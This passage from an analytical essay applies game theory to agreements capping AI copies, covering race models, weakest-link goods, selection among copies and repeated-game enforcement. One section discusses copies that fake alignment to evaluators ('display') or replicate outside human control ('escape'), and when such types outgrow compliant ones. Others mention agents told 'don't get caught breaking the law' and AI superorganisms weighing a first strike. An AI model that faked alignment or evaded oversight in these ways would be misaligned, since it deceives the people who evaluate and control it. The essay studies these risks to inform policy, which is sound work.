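A lead in the number of copies would compound only if its holder used the proceeds to run still more copies. A firm that exceeded the cap by 500 copies and stopped there would have a steady advantage at most. If it did reinvest, imitation by rivals might slow the growth of its lead less than it does for technology in general. A rival can learn a better training technique from a published paper, but to run more copies it has to build or rent its own data centres.

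### The RAND model: a prize for coming first

Models of the race to build advanced AI treat the advantage more formally. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, published by the research organisation RAND, describe two countries that each choose a normal or an accelerated pace of development. Exactly one of them will be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. The winner gets a prize A, and the other gets a smaller prize B from adopting the technology later. (These letters stand for prizes here, not firms.)

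At equal pace, each country has a 50% chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance is x, which is below 50%. Accelerating means putting less effort into safety, so if either country does it, both bear a cost c. A country that accelerates alone improves its chance of the larger prize by 0.5 − x, which is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

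If c is larger, it is a coordination game with two equilibria, in the form of an assurance game.

Let A be 10, B be 4 and x be 25%. The extra chance of winning is then worth 0.25 × (10 − 4) = 1.5. If c is 1, a country that accelerates alone has an expected payoff of 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 4 − 1 = 7.5. The table gives a country's expected payoff in each outcome, for two values of c.

| Outcome for one country | c = 1 | c = 2 |
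|---|---|---|
| It alone accelerates | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| Neither accelerates | 7 | 7 |
| Both accelerate | 6 | 5 |
| Only its rival accelerates | 4.5 | 3.5 |

When c is 1, each country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, but both end up with 6 when they could have had 7 by both holding back. When c is 2, a country no longer gains by accelerating if its rival holds back, because it gets 6.5 instead of 7. It still does better to accelerate if its rival does, so it should hold back only if it is more than 75% sure that its rival will too.

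A country gains by hurrying only to the extent that coming first is better than coming second, so the total value of AI does not affect the result. Abraham and colleagues cite a McKinsey estimate that puts this value at up to $17.1–25.6 trillion a year worldwide. If both prizes rose by the same amount, A − B would stay the same, and so would each country's best reply.

In a longer version of the model, the race lasts for many rounds. AGI fails to arrive in each round with probability p, and meanwhile the countries earn ordinary returns on the AI they have. If each country chooses one pace and sticks to it, mutual restraint is stable when

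((1 − p) / p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < R,

where R is what a country earns per round if both hold back, minus what it earns by accelerating alone. Take the case with c at 2 and let p be 90%. The left side is about −0.056, so restraint fails if accelerating earns more than 0.056 extra per round. That seems tiny next to a prize of 10, but a country can expect to collect it nine times before AGI arrives. Nine such payments come to 0.5, which is the margin by which accelerating alone loses in the table. This matters for copy caps because extra copies can earn money from their first day, and modest earnings could undo an agreement that a distant prize would leave intact.

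### The moratorium model: a winner's advantage and four worlds

Roussel and colleagues ask when two states would pause work on superintelligence out of self-interest. If the winner keeps control of its AI, it gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If W is 1, the winner takes everything. If the winner loses control of its AI, both states get −C. Pausing sets the safety level s at 1, so a state that pauses and still wins never loses control. Racing sets s at 0.85, so a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control. Roussel and colleagues base that figure on surveys of AI researchers.

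The likely winner also depends on the capability gap between the states and on technological uncertainty, σ (sigma). When σ is small, a slight lead or a little extra speed nearly decides the race, and when it is large, luck matters more. A state that races gets a speed boost B, which in this model equals (1 − s)/σ. With s at 0.85 and σ at 0.1, B is 1.5, and a state that races while an equally capable rival pauses wins 82% of the time.

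The model has four possible "worlds":

- In Safe Harmony, both states do best to pause.
- In Trust, the states are in an assurance game.
- In Preemption, both race. If the states are equal, this world is a prisoner's dilemma, since both would prefer a joint pause.
- In Subversion, the leader pauses while the state behind it races to catch up. This requires a capability gap.

For equal states, two thresholds separate the first three worlds. A joint pause is stable if

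C ≥ W(1 − e^(−B)) / (2(1 − s)) − 1,

and pausing is best even against a racer if

C ≥ sW(e^B − 1) / (2(1 − s)) − 1.

The first threshold is easy to check when W is 1. If both states pause, each wins half the time and has an expected value of 0.5. A lone racer wins 82% of the time and keeps control in 85% of those cases, so its expected value is about 0.695 − 0.123C. The two values are equal when C is about 1.6, so a joint pause is stable if the gap between total defeat and losing control is at least about 1.6 times the gap between victory and total defeat.

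| Winner's advantage W | Uncertainty σ | Joint pause stable from | Pausing best even alone from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | C ≈ 1.6 | C ≈ 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | C ≈ 0.8 | C ≈ 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | C ≈ 0.8 | C ≈ 2.2 |

If the loser keeps 30% of the value of victory, the harm from lost control needed to make a joint pause stable falls by half. Doubling the uncertainty lowers that threshold by about as much and the other threshold much further, because speed is then a less reliable way to win. Similarly, 500 extra copies should give a firm less reason to break the cap if a breakthrough depends more on having the right idea than on the number of copies looking for it.

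### Why neither model produces chicken

The RAND model rules out a game of chicken because a second racer is assumed to add no harm. A country facing a racer therefore loses nothing by racing too, and it improves its chance of the larger prize. The RAND model matches the copy model exactly if a is (0.5 − x)(A − B), b is 0, and the first harm and total harm are both c.

The report's appendix nevertheless lists two ways the game could become chicken. Both require the slower country to be more likely to win. One also requires the second prize to be larger than the first, and the other requires c to be negative. A larger second prize does not produce chicken. If x is above 0.5 and B is larger than A, then (0.5 − x) and (A − B) are both negative, so their product is positive and racing is still the best reply to a racer. Chicken is therefore possible only if c is negative, which would mean that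 reckless development benefits everyone. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two accelerating countries caused more risk than one.

In the moratorium model, a second racer adds little risk. If the two states are equal, a lone racer wins 82% of the time and then has a 15% chance of losing control, so the total risk of losing control is about 12%. If both race, the risk is 15%. A state that joins the race therefore adds less than three percentage points to the risk and raises its own chance of winning from 18% to 50%.

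For the game to be chicken, C would have to be high enough to make a state pause against a racer, but low enough to make it race against a state that pauses. The threshold for pausing against a racer would therefore have to be lower than the threshold for a joint pause, which happens only if s·e^B is below 1. With s at 0.85 and σ at 0.1, s·e^B is about 3.8. It drops below 1 if σ is above roughly 0.92, when speed hardly affects who wins. But then 1 − e^(−B) is smaller than 1 − s, so the threshold for a joint pause is below W/2 − 1, which is negative. C would have to be negative too, which means lost control would have to be better than total defeat.

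Neither model produces a game of chicken, but this is weak evidence about copy caps because it follows from the models' assumptions about the harm a second violator does.

### Where copying differs from a race

Both models end with one winner. That may be reasonable for a technology that would transform everything on arrival, but a competition in copying has no set endpoint. Two firms can both run more copies, earn more and go on competing for years. Even a joint pause in the moratorium model ends with a safe victory for one state, whereas a cap that both parties keep to could leave them level indefinitely. Roussel and colleagues concede that the loser of a race might later build its own superintelligence, a possibility their model leaves out.

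An operator can also switch extra copies off. A firm running 1,500 copies can return to 1,000 within minutes, whereas a country cannot easily undo the invention of AGI. The firm's gain from breaking the cap therefore depends on how long the extra copies run. If they bring in 4 a year and the firm has to stop after three months, it gains 1. The first harm is 3 for a full year and less for a shorter breach, so breaking the cap might still be worthwhile, but the stakes are lower and the rival has time to respond.

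A firm that switches off copies keeps the customers it has won and whatever the copies discovered. If it used them to design better chips or train a stronger model, its lead may outlast them. An operator can also switch off only the copies it still controls. The race models are therefore a better guide to short breaches with lasting results than to ordinary commercial copying.

### Does racing pay?

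Critics of a moratorium on superintelligence argue that each state has an incentive to defect even if all would be better off with an agreement. Roussel and colleagues cite Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) for this view. They also quote James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, who wrote that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". As evidence, he noted that shortly after public figures called for a ban, the head of Alibaba announced a plan for superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment. Like the claim that someone else will build advanced AI anyway, this is an argument against stopping alone, so it can support only a defensive motive.

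Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that racing is self-defeating. In Roussel and colleagues' summary, racing maximises the dangers of war between great powers and of losing control of AI, so states are in a trust dilemma, another name for an assurance game, and restraint is the only sound strategy. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025) instead questions whether the winner would gain a decisive advantage. In the models' terms, *The Manhattan Trap* argues that C is large, and *Against racing to AGI* that W is smaller than people assume. A large enough C would make a joint pause stable even if W were 1, and a modest C would be enough if W were sufficiently small.

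An AI system powerful enough to let one state dominate the others would also be very dangerous if nobody controlled it. This may be the most convincing reason to doubt that racing is worthwhile. Abraham and colleagues mention such a link between the prize and the danger as a possible extension of their model. Suppose the shared cost is always k times the difference between the prizes, so that c = k(A − B). The condition for a prisoner's dilemma then becomes 0.5 − x > k, which is the same whether the prize is a new market or control of the world. With x at 25%, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if k is below 0.25 and an assurance game if it is above. Someone who thinks racing is worthwhile because the prize is enormous would need to explain why the danger does not grow with it.

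The link is probably weaker for copying. A firm could reasonably expect steady profits from five hundred extra copies that answer customers' questions, and those copies may contribute little to harmful selection. Copies that do AI research might give the firm a larger lead, but they also help determine which variants multiply next.

Governments' views of the danger may be changing. Roussel and colleagues note that 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023, and that several later set up AI safety institutes. But signing a declaration requires little of a government, so it is weak evidence of how much advantage that government would give up. Roussel and colleagues also say that competition still dominates.

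### Sharing the gains and threatening violators

If parties race because second place is so much worse than first, they could agree to share the benefits. In the RAND example with c at 1, raising the second prize from 4 to anything above 6 ends the prisoner's dilemma. The winner could also transfer just over 1 to the loser, which would leave the winner with just under 9 and the loser with just over 5. The difference would then be less than 4, and the extra chance of winning would be worth less than 1. But unless the prizes are equal, each country still has a motive to race if the other does. The result is an assurance game, in which the countries still have to trust each other.

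They would also have to trust the promise to share, since nobody could force a country with a decisive advantage to pay. Parties to a copy cap may find this easier, because income from copying arrives gradually and others soon notice if a party stops paying. Suppose a firm that breaks the cap owes its rival a fixed share of its gain, and let a be 3, b be 1, the first harm 3 and the total harm 5, as in the prisoner's dilemma above. A firm that breaks the cap alone gains 4 before harm. If it owes more than 25% of that, it keeps less than the first harm of 3, so it has no offensive motive to break the cap. If it owes more than 50%, its rival receives more than 2 in compensation. The rival then loses less by keeping the cap than the 4 it would lose by breaking it too, which removes the defensive motive as well. A fine of the same size paid to a third party would deter a lone violator equally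 well, but it would not compensate the rival.

Threats can also reduce the expected gain. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a form of deterrence they call mutual assured AI malfunction. Under it, a state that tries to dominate through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, for instance through cyberattacks or, at the extreme, strikes on data centres.

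Disabling the extra copies would not be enough to deter a firm from breaking a copy cap. Suppose a rival has a 50% chance of disabling them before they have earned anything or caused any harm. With the same numbers, the firm gains 1 if the sabotage fails and nothing if it succeeds, so it still expects to gain 0.5. To deter the firm, successful sabotage would have to inflict more than 1 in further damage, for example by destroying chips that the firm also needs for its permitted copies.

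The threat must also be credible, meaning that the rival would want to carry it out. In this example, a party that keeps the cap loses 6 if its rival breaks it, so a 50% chance of stopping the breach is worth 3. If it expects to lose more than that from retaliation, it will probably hold back, and the violator may guess this. Sabotage may also only delay the violator. A computer worm destroyed some of Iran's uranium centrifuges in the late 2000s but did not end the enrichment programme. Copies are even easier to replace than centrifuges if the weights survive and the owner can find other chips. A saboteur would therefore have to attack data centres or their power supply, which the target might regard as an act of war.

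## Does the harm begin with one violator or only with several?

In an assurance game, the gain from breaking the cap, G, is smaller than the harm from the first violator, h1, but larger than the harm a second violator adds, h2 − h1. This requires the first violator to do more damage than the second, so h1 must be more than half of h2. Chicken requires the second violator to do more damage, so h1 must be less than half of h2. If both do equal damage, the game can only be harmony, a prisoner's dilemma or deadlock.

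Nobody seems to have measured these harms for AI copies. One argument implies that the first violator does nearly all the damage, and another implies that it does very little.

### The argument that one violator is enough

Suppose A keeps the cap and runs 1,000 copies. B also starts with 1,000 but doubles its number every month.

| Month | A's copies | B's copies | B's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
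| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 8,000 | 88.9% |
| 6 | 1,000 | 64,000 | 98.5% |
| 12 | 1,000 | 4,096,000 | 99.98% |

After t months, B's share is 2ᵗ / (2ᵗ + 1). The argument goes as follows:

1. A capped population stays the same size, while an uncapped one can grow as long as its owner finds chips and work for it.
2. After enough growth, nearly all copies are therefore uncapped.
3. Among the uncapped copies, variants that multiply faster become more common.
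4. The harm to each party depends on what most copies are like.

If A now breaks the cap too, the uncapped share rises only from 99.98% to 100%. The first violation therefore does almost all the harm and the second adds almost none, so the game cannot be chicken. It is an assurance game if G is less than h1. If G is greater than h1, it is a prisoner's dilemma, unless the extra output is valuable enough to make the game deadlock.

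Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, makes a similar argument about future minds in general. If some of them keep leisure and other things they value while the rest only maximise their own reproduction, the second group will come to dominate even if it starts as a minority. In Bostrom's account, a group can lose this competition either by losing its resources and dying out, or by keeping its numbers but becoming an ever smaller fraction of the whole. A's copies lose in the second way. Bostrom thinks even this would be a disaster, because the fast multipliers would consume resources that others would have put to better use.

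The weakest premise is probably that harm depends on what most copies are like. If every copy that skips a safety check causes its own accidents, harm depends on the number of such copies, and a second violator that grows as fast as the first doubles the harm. An assurance game is then impossible too, as Chicken already was. A worldwide shortage of chips would restore the first result, since a second violator could then grow mainly by taking chips from the first.

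The size of the breach matters too. A firm that runs 1,500 copies while its rival runs 1,000 has 60% of the total, which is well short of nearly all of it. Doubling from 1,000 copies every month for a year would require hardware for about four million. The argument therefore applies to a breach that keeps growing.

Lo and Zhao's model, in which all copies share a limited human capacity for repair, gives this argument some support. As the population grows, the share of aligned behaviour that selection favours falls linearly to zero at a critical size and stays there. With the values from one of their simulations, the share is about 48% in a very small population and 24% at half the critical size. Two small violators would each lower the share by the same amount, but one large violator could eliminate it alone. A second violator might still do harm after that, because AI's influence on humans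 in the model keeps growing as the population does.

### Weakest-link public goods

A public good benefits everyone in a group, including those who did not help provide it. Standard theory assumes that the amount everyone gets is the sum of the members' contributions. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) considered two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the amount equals the smallest contribution, as when a sea wall protects an island only as well as its lowest stretch. Under the best-shot rule, it equals the largest contribution, as when several laboratories look for a cure and only one has to find it.

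Restraint in copying can be treated as a public good. Each party contributes 1 if it keeps the cap and 0 if it breaks the cap, and H is the harm to each party if every party breaks the cap.

| Rule | First harm | Added harm | Game if G is small | Game if G is large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | H | 0 | assurance game (G below H) | prisoner's dilemma |
| Sum | H/2 | H/2 | harmony (G below H/2) | prisoner's dilemma |
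| Best shot | 0 | H | chicken (G below H) | prisoner's dilemma |

In the last column, the game is deadlock instead if the extra output, b, exceeds H. If one violator is enough to cause the harm, restraint is a weakest-link good, which means the least careful party sets the level for everyone.

Hirshleifer showed that people come closer to providing enough of a public good under the weakest-link rule than under the sum rule, and fall further short under the best-shot rule. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution decides the result, so nobody can leave the work to others. He used this to explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on each person doing their duty.

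In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested the predictions in the laboratory and found strong support for them. But their players moved in sequence, so the later player could respond to the earlier one. Parties to a copy cap may have to choose without knowing what the others chose. Since mistrust is the main problem in an assurance game, the experiments probably make cooperation look easier than it would be under a cap.

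Many real cases are less extreme. *Introductions of Invasive Species* (Burnett, 2006) models the prevention of invasive species as a "weaker link" good. A region that does more than the least careful one still adds some protection, but each further effort adds less. A copy cap might work similarly, with the first violator causing, for example, 70% of the total harm. If the total is 10, the first harm is 7 and the added harm is 3, so the game is an assurance game for any G between 3 and 7.

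### The argument that it takes several

The opposing argument looks at what happens inside one owner's population:

1. Exact copies of one system do not vary, so selection has nothing to choose between.
2. If variants do appear, the owner can delete them.
3. An owner that is far enough ahead of its rivals does not have to run whichever variant multiplies fastest.
4. Two owners that both copy without limit do have to, because the one with the slower variants falls behind.

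On this view, the harm comes from rivalry between powers that copy AIs, so the first violator does little harm by itself, but the total harm is large once there are several. The game is chicken if G is greater than the harm from the first violator and less than the harm a second violator adds.

Current technology gives some support to the premise about exact copies. According to *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026), modern AI systems do not naturally have heritable variation, and a random change to a single trained model tends to make it worse. Bostrom adds that error-correcting codes and repeated checks could make copying errors negligible.

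*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes how an owner of emulations, which are software copies of human brains, could deal with variants. The owner could save an emulation whose loyalties it has tested, run copies of it for a short time, and delete them before experience changes their values, replacing them with fresh copies of the same saved state. Shulman uses the term "superorganism" for a group whose members accept such deletion for the sake of shared aims. A superorganism could also refrain from excess copying to keep the price of its work high. Shulman's talk *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (2010) applied the idea to intelligent software in general. Operators of today's AI systems do something similar when they end one copy and start another from the stored weights.

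Rivalry puts those who show this kind of restraint at a disadvantage. Shulman expects that under Malthusian competition, a small gain in productivity would let a superorganism expand enormously, while falling behind could leave it unable to pay for its hardware. This would pressure it to adopt changes that raise output, even at the risk of insanity or altered values. A country could forbid such changes, but it might drop the ban if less regulated countries grew faster.

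Bostrom reaches the same conclusion about powers in general. A local power might control evolution within its own population, but selection would reappear among the powers and favour those that cared only about output. He thinks only a singleton could prevent this. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It could be a dictatorship, a democratic world republic or even a moral code that everyone has reason to follow. *The Future of Human Evolution* adds a stable alliance of leading powers, which could suppress selection without any one party dominating the others.

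### Do one owner's copies stay the same?

Copies that start out identical can still diverge. Bostrom acknowledges that error correction does not prevent changes from learning or from new combinations of parts, and that preventing those might require a completely static society. AI copies can keep notes and memories, and firms fine-tune versions for different customers. Lo and Zhao's *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) distinguishes Darwinian evolution, in which selection acts on existing variants, from Lamarckian evolution, in which later models or agents inherit improvements that earlier ones learned, and neither requires a copying error.

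An owner may also want variation. Shulman imagines an owner that trains thousands or millions of copies in different ways, uses the best performers as the template for the next generation and deletes the rest. The owner chooses the test, but selection favours any copy that passes it. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* notes that a system can spread by merely appearing useful. Teams inside one firm also compete for hardware, and a team with a deadline may prefer the faster variant even if the firm has no serious rival.

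All the models in *Self-Replicating Language Models* descended from one ancestor, and the population still evolved, so a common origin is not enough to prevent selection. But those models could make inexact copies of themselves, whereas a firm that copies a file of weights makes almost no errors. Its copies would vary mainly through what they learn and how people adapt them.

The premise about exact copies is therefore reasonable for a few hours of work and doubtful over months. An owner could make it hold for longer by resetting its copies often, but copies that remember a customer's project are worth more than copies that have to start again. An owner under little competitive pressure could accept that loss.

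### Could a dominant owner hold selection down?

Lo and Zhao's model includes a penalty on replication, which shows how such an attempt might fail. Humans evaluate AI copies and restrict those they judge to be self-directed, meaning they spend all their resources on their own replication. A copy judged self-directed loses a fraction π of its offspring, the new copies its work would otherwise pay for. The evaluators are wrong with probability ε.

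Four types of copy compete. Self-directed copies accept the risk of a penalty. Compliant copies really serve humans, at a cost c. "Display" copies are self-directed but pay a cost c_D to look aligned, and "escape" copies pay c_E to replicate outside the channels that humans control. Real compliance grows fastest only if

c / (1 − 2ε + cε) < π < (min(c_D, c_E) − c) / (ε(1 − c)).

In Lo and Zhao's example, service reduces a copy's offspring by 10%, looking aligned by 15%, and escape by 20%. Evaluators are wrong 10% of the time. The table shows each type's growth as a fraction of a self-directed copy's growth without any penalty.

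| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Display | Escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | **0.910** | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | **0.873** | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | **0.850** | 0.800 |

Compliance wins only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. With a weaker penalty, copies do better by directing themselves. A harsher one hurts compliant copies too, because evaluators sometimes penalise them by mistake, while display and escape copies avoid the penalty.

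Better evaluation helps more than harsher punishment. If evaluators were wrong only 2% of the time, any penalty above about 10% would favour compliance. If looking aligned reduced a copy's payoff by 11% instead of 15%, and evaluators were still wrong 10% of the time, no penalty would favour compliance. These results assume that all four types already exist. Selection cannot spread a type that is absent, so an owner that keeps resetting its copies to a trusted state might never have to deal with display copies.

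Unlike this penalty, a copy cap restricts copies regardless of how they behave. Suppose a cap reduces offspring by the same fraction for every copy that inspectors count. Self-directed copies would still multiply faster than compliant ones, and with the figures above, escape copies would multiply fastest once the reduction exceeded 20%. An owner that wants helpful copies therefore has to select them itself, with or without a cap.

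Humans also have to keep treating aligned copies better than self-directed ones. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, aligned behaviour lowers a copy's fitness by 5%, and humans stop this better treatment once their control ends. Within one human generation, or 50 AI generations, the ratio of fully aligned to self-directed copies falls to about 8% of what it was.

Even an owner able to suppress selection may not want to. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* tells an optimistic story about a laboratory, OpenMind, that discovers how to build human-level AI and sells it cheaply enough to discourage competitors. Its researchers are trustworthy and are not corrupted by power, so most human-level AI turns out as they intended. Hendrycks considers this highly improbable. In his less optimistic story, many companies adapt AI agents to their own purposes, and some replace the rule "don't break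 the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law". OpenMind's customers might do the same unless OpenMind stopped them.

A violator with 500 extra copies would have nothing like OpenMind's position. In a more modest version of the argument, a firm whose only rival keeps to the cap has enough of a lead to choose safer, slower variants, but would lose that freedom if the rival expanded too. This seems plausible for two firms with a market to themselves, but less so if other competitors are outside the agreement.

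### Dominance as a separate harm

If the violator gains a decisive advantage, the other parties have to live under its rule. Bostrom points out that when a state is badly governed, other states may overtake it, some of its people may leave, and better-run countries provide an example for reform. A bad singleton, meaning a single power that governs the whole world, faces none of these checks.

Shulman also describes a military danger. Suppose a first strike would destroy a rival completely, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. Individuals who care about their own survival would probably not attack. A superorganism might, because it could replace the lost copies once it had new hardware, and its members would see the losses as much like ordinary deletion.

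In the copy model, the first harm includes only harm from selection. Dominance instead increases l, the amount a party loses to its rival by keeping the cap while the rival breaks it, and so strengthens the defensive motive. In the earlier example of chicken, b is 1, l is 3, the first harm is 1 and the added harm is 6. Because b + l is less than the added harm, a party does better by keeping the cap if its rival breaks it.

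Now suppose the violator would become dominant, which raises l to 8. A party that keeps the cap while its rival breaks it loses 9, and a party that breaks it too loses 6. Breaking the cap is then better whatever the rival does, so the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

This is a serious problem for the argument that the game is chicken. The first violation is supposed to do little harm because a lone violator could be strong enough to control selection, but a violator that strong is dangerous to leave unopposed. The game is still chicken only if a party would rather submit to a dominant rival than compete with it by copying too. Someone who agrees with Bostrom that unchecked evolution could eliminate everything people value might prefer to submit, but most governments probably would not.

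### What would decide between the two arguments

The most useful observation would be how far selection changes a population of copies when one owner exceeds the limit, and how much further it goes when a second owner does so too. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) offers a possible design. It models 512 users who run AI assistants with little supervision. They start with different preferences about which model to use and what general direction to give it, and less successful users tend to imitate more successful ones. Each compares results with a random peer and copies that peer's approach with probability

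1 / (1 + e^(−βΔ)),

where Δ is how much better the peer did and β is the strength of selection. If βΔ is 2, the probability is 88%.

Researchers could divide such a population between two owners and run it with zero, one and two violators. In each case, they could measure how common an unwanted trait, such as skipping a check, becomes. The table shows two possible results.

| Copies that skip the check | No violator | One violator | Two violators | Game the result makes possible |
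|---|---|---|---|---|
| First possible result | 2% | 32% | 42% | assurance game |
| Second possible result | 2% | 7% | 42% | chicken |

In the first case, one violator causes 30 of the 40 percentage points of increase, and in the second only 5. If harm is proportional to the increase, the game can't be chicken when one violator causes more than half of it. If harm depends on the number of bad copies, the researchers would have to count those copies instead.

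They would also have to study the two populations together. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) proves that two lineages that would each decline alone can grow when they interact. It also argues that evidence of natural selection must show that inherited differences affect which lineages leave descendants.

Firms could check their own records for evidence. If an unwanted trait spreads among a firm's copies even while the firm has a comfortable lead and resets them regularly, having a single owner is evidently not enough to prevent selection. If such traits spread only after a rival expands, the case for treating the situation as a game of chicken is stronger. Neither records nor experiments could show how a party with a decisive advantage would behave, so the first harm from a dominant violator would remain largely a matter of judgment.

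## Can a violation be seen in time to answer it?

So far, each party has chosen once, without seeing the other's choice. Parties to a real copy cap would choose again every month or year, and they would learn something about each other in between. The effect depends on the game. Suppose the payoffs are the same as in the earlier examples, but A moves first and B sees A's choice before responding. A's payoff is listed first.

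| Game | If A keeps the cap | If A breaks the cap | A does best to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance game | B keeps it: 0 / 0 | B breaks it: −7 / −7 | keep it |
| Prisoner's dilemma | B breaks it: −6 / 1 | B breaks it: −4 / −4 | break it |
| Chicken | B breaks it: −4 / 3 | B keeps it: 3 / −4 | break it |

In the assurance game, mistrust is the only obstacle to keeping the cap, and visibility removes it. Even imperfect information can be enough. Suppose A thinks there is a 40% chance that B is keeping the cap, but in this example needs that chance to be 50% before keeping the cap itself. If an inspector whose reports are right 80% of the time says that B is keeping it, the probability rises to 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.12), or 73%, and A does best to keep the cap too.

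In a game of chicken, visibility helps whichever party commits first. If A breaks the cap and B sees that it is too late to stop A, B gives way. But the commitment has to be hard to undo. A can switch off the extra copies, so a long contract for their work would convince B more than the copies themselves.

In the prisoner's dilemma, B breaks the cap whatever it sees the other party do. Seeing a violation helps only if the parties will meet again, because each can then use its current move to reward or punish the other's earlier moves, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* notes.

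### Repeated play and the grim trigger

Suppose the parties play the prisoner's dilemma in every period, with no known last period. Each values a payoff in the next period at δ (delta) times the same payoff now, where δ is between 0 and 1. Both use a grim trigger, keeping the cap until they see a violation and then breaking it permanently.

Let T be the payoff from breaking the cap alone, R the payoff when both keep it and P the payoff when both break it. If a violation stays hidden for L periods, the violator gets T in each of them and P in every later period. The first L periods carry a share 1 − δ^L of the total weight and the rest carry δ^L, so breaking the cap does not pay if

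T(1 − δ^L) + Pδ^L ≤ R, which rearranges to δ^L ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

In the earlier example T is 1, R is 0 and P is −4, so δ^L must be at least 0.2. The threat therefore deters violations that stay hidden for up to 15 periods if δ is 0.9, but only up to 2 periods if δ is 0.5.

Fifteen periods is surprisingly long, but the violator gains only 1 per period and then loses 4 per period forever, so even a distant punishment outweighs the gain. If the harm from selection took decades to arrive, P would be less of a threat. The condition also covers only the violator's incentives. If a party breaks the cap anyway, a rival that complies loses 6 per period until it discovers the violation.

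The weight δ can also include the chance that the game continues. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) reports an experiment in which people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with an AI, with an 80% chance of another round after each one. The payoffs are 37 for defecting alone, 30 for cooperating together and 17 for defecting together, so the ratio is 7/20, or 0.35. The players see each other's moves after every round, but by the formula above, a grim trigger would still work if defection stayed hidden for four rounds.

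A cap that expired on a known date would be fragile in a prisoner's dilemma. Nobody can punish a violation in the last period, so both parties break the cap then. They therefore have nothing to lose by breaking it in the period before, and the same reasoning works back to the first. Friedman and Oprea trace this argument to John Nash in *A Continuous Dilemma*. In an assurance game, the cap could survive to the end, because even in the last period each party does best by keeping it if the other does.

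The grim trigger is one example of a wider result called the folk theorem. Roughly, if the parties are patient enough, repeated play can sustain any pattern that gives each of them more on average than it could guarantee itself against hostile opponents. Restraint is one such pattern, but Friedman and Oprea stress that permanent defection and many outcomes in between are also equilibria.

### Mistrust returns

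Each party can then either use the grim trigger or break the cap from the start. With δ at 0.9 and a lag of five periods, the average payoffs per period are as follows.

| | B uses the grim trigger | B always breaks |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses the grim trigger** | 0 / 0 | −4.82 / −1.95 |
| **A always breaks** | −1.95 / −4.82 | −4 / −4 |

This is an assurance game, because the grim trigger and always breaking the limit are each the best reply to themselves. In *The Stag Hunt*, Skyrms (2001) gives an example in which each round has a 60% chance of being followed by another. Two trigger players get 7.5 each, and two defectors get 5 each. When a defector meets a trigger player, the defector gets 7 and the trigger player gets 4. Skyrms concludes that repetition turns the problem of cooperation into the problem of the stag hunt rather than solving it.

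The lag determines how much trust each party needs. The table shows how likely a party must be to face a grim trigger before it should use one itself, with δ still at 0.9.

| Detection lag, in periods | Average payoff from always breaking against a grim trigger | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.50 | 5% |
| 5 | −1.95 | 30% |
| 10 | −0.74 | 64% |
| 15 | −0.03 | 98% |

With a detection lag of 15 periods, restraint is still an equilibrium, but a party would have to be almost certain that its rival would hold back too before risking it. Faster detection makes cheating less attractive and limits what a party loses by trusting a rival that cheats.

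The parties must also agree on what they are enforcing. *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that a repeated prisoner's dilemma has several cooperative equilibria, which favour different players. One firm might insist on equal caps of 1,000 copies and the other on caps in proportion to its customers. If each punishes the other for exceeding the limit it considers fair, both can end up ignoring caps for ever, even though both wanted one.

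### A race that firms can slow down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for AI firms to slow down so that safety research could catch up. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking firms would do this without a government forcing them to.

At every moment each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold that neither firm controls rises at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1. Disaster can strike only while the more capable firm is above the threshold, and it would end both firms' profits for good. The rate at which it strikes, called the hazard, may rise with that firm's distance above the threshold.

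If the firms' capabilities are A₁ and A₂, the first firm earns profit at the rate

e^(αA₁ − βA₂),

where α (alpha) measures how much its own progress helps it and β (beta) how much its rival's progress hurts it. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is larger than β, so both firms earn more if they advance together. Each firm discounts later profit at a rate r, which is greater than α − β.

They compare two ways of playing. In racing, both firms always go at full speed. In pacing, when the firms are level on the threshold, both advance at speed g and stay safe. If one firm is ahead, the other races to catch up, and the leader may slow down and wait, perhaps after racing a little further.

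The result depends on the effective hazard, the constant hazard at which racing from the threshold would be worth as much as it is under the actual hazard, which may rise.

| Effective hazard | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| below (1 − g)(α − β) | racing only |
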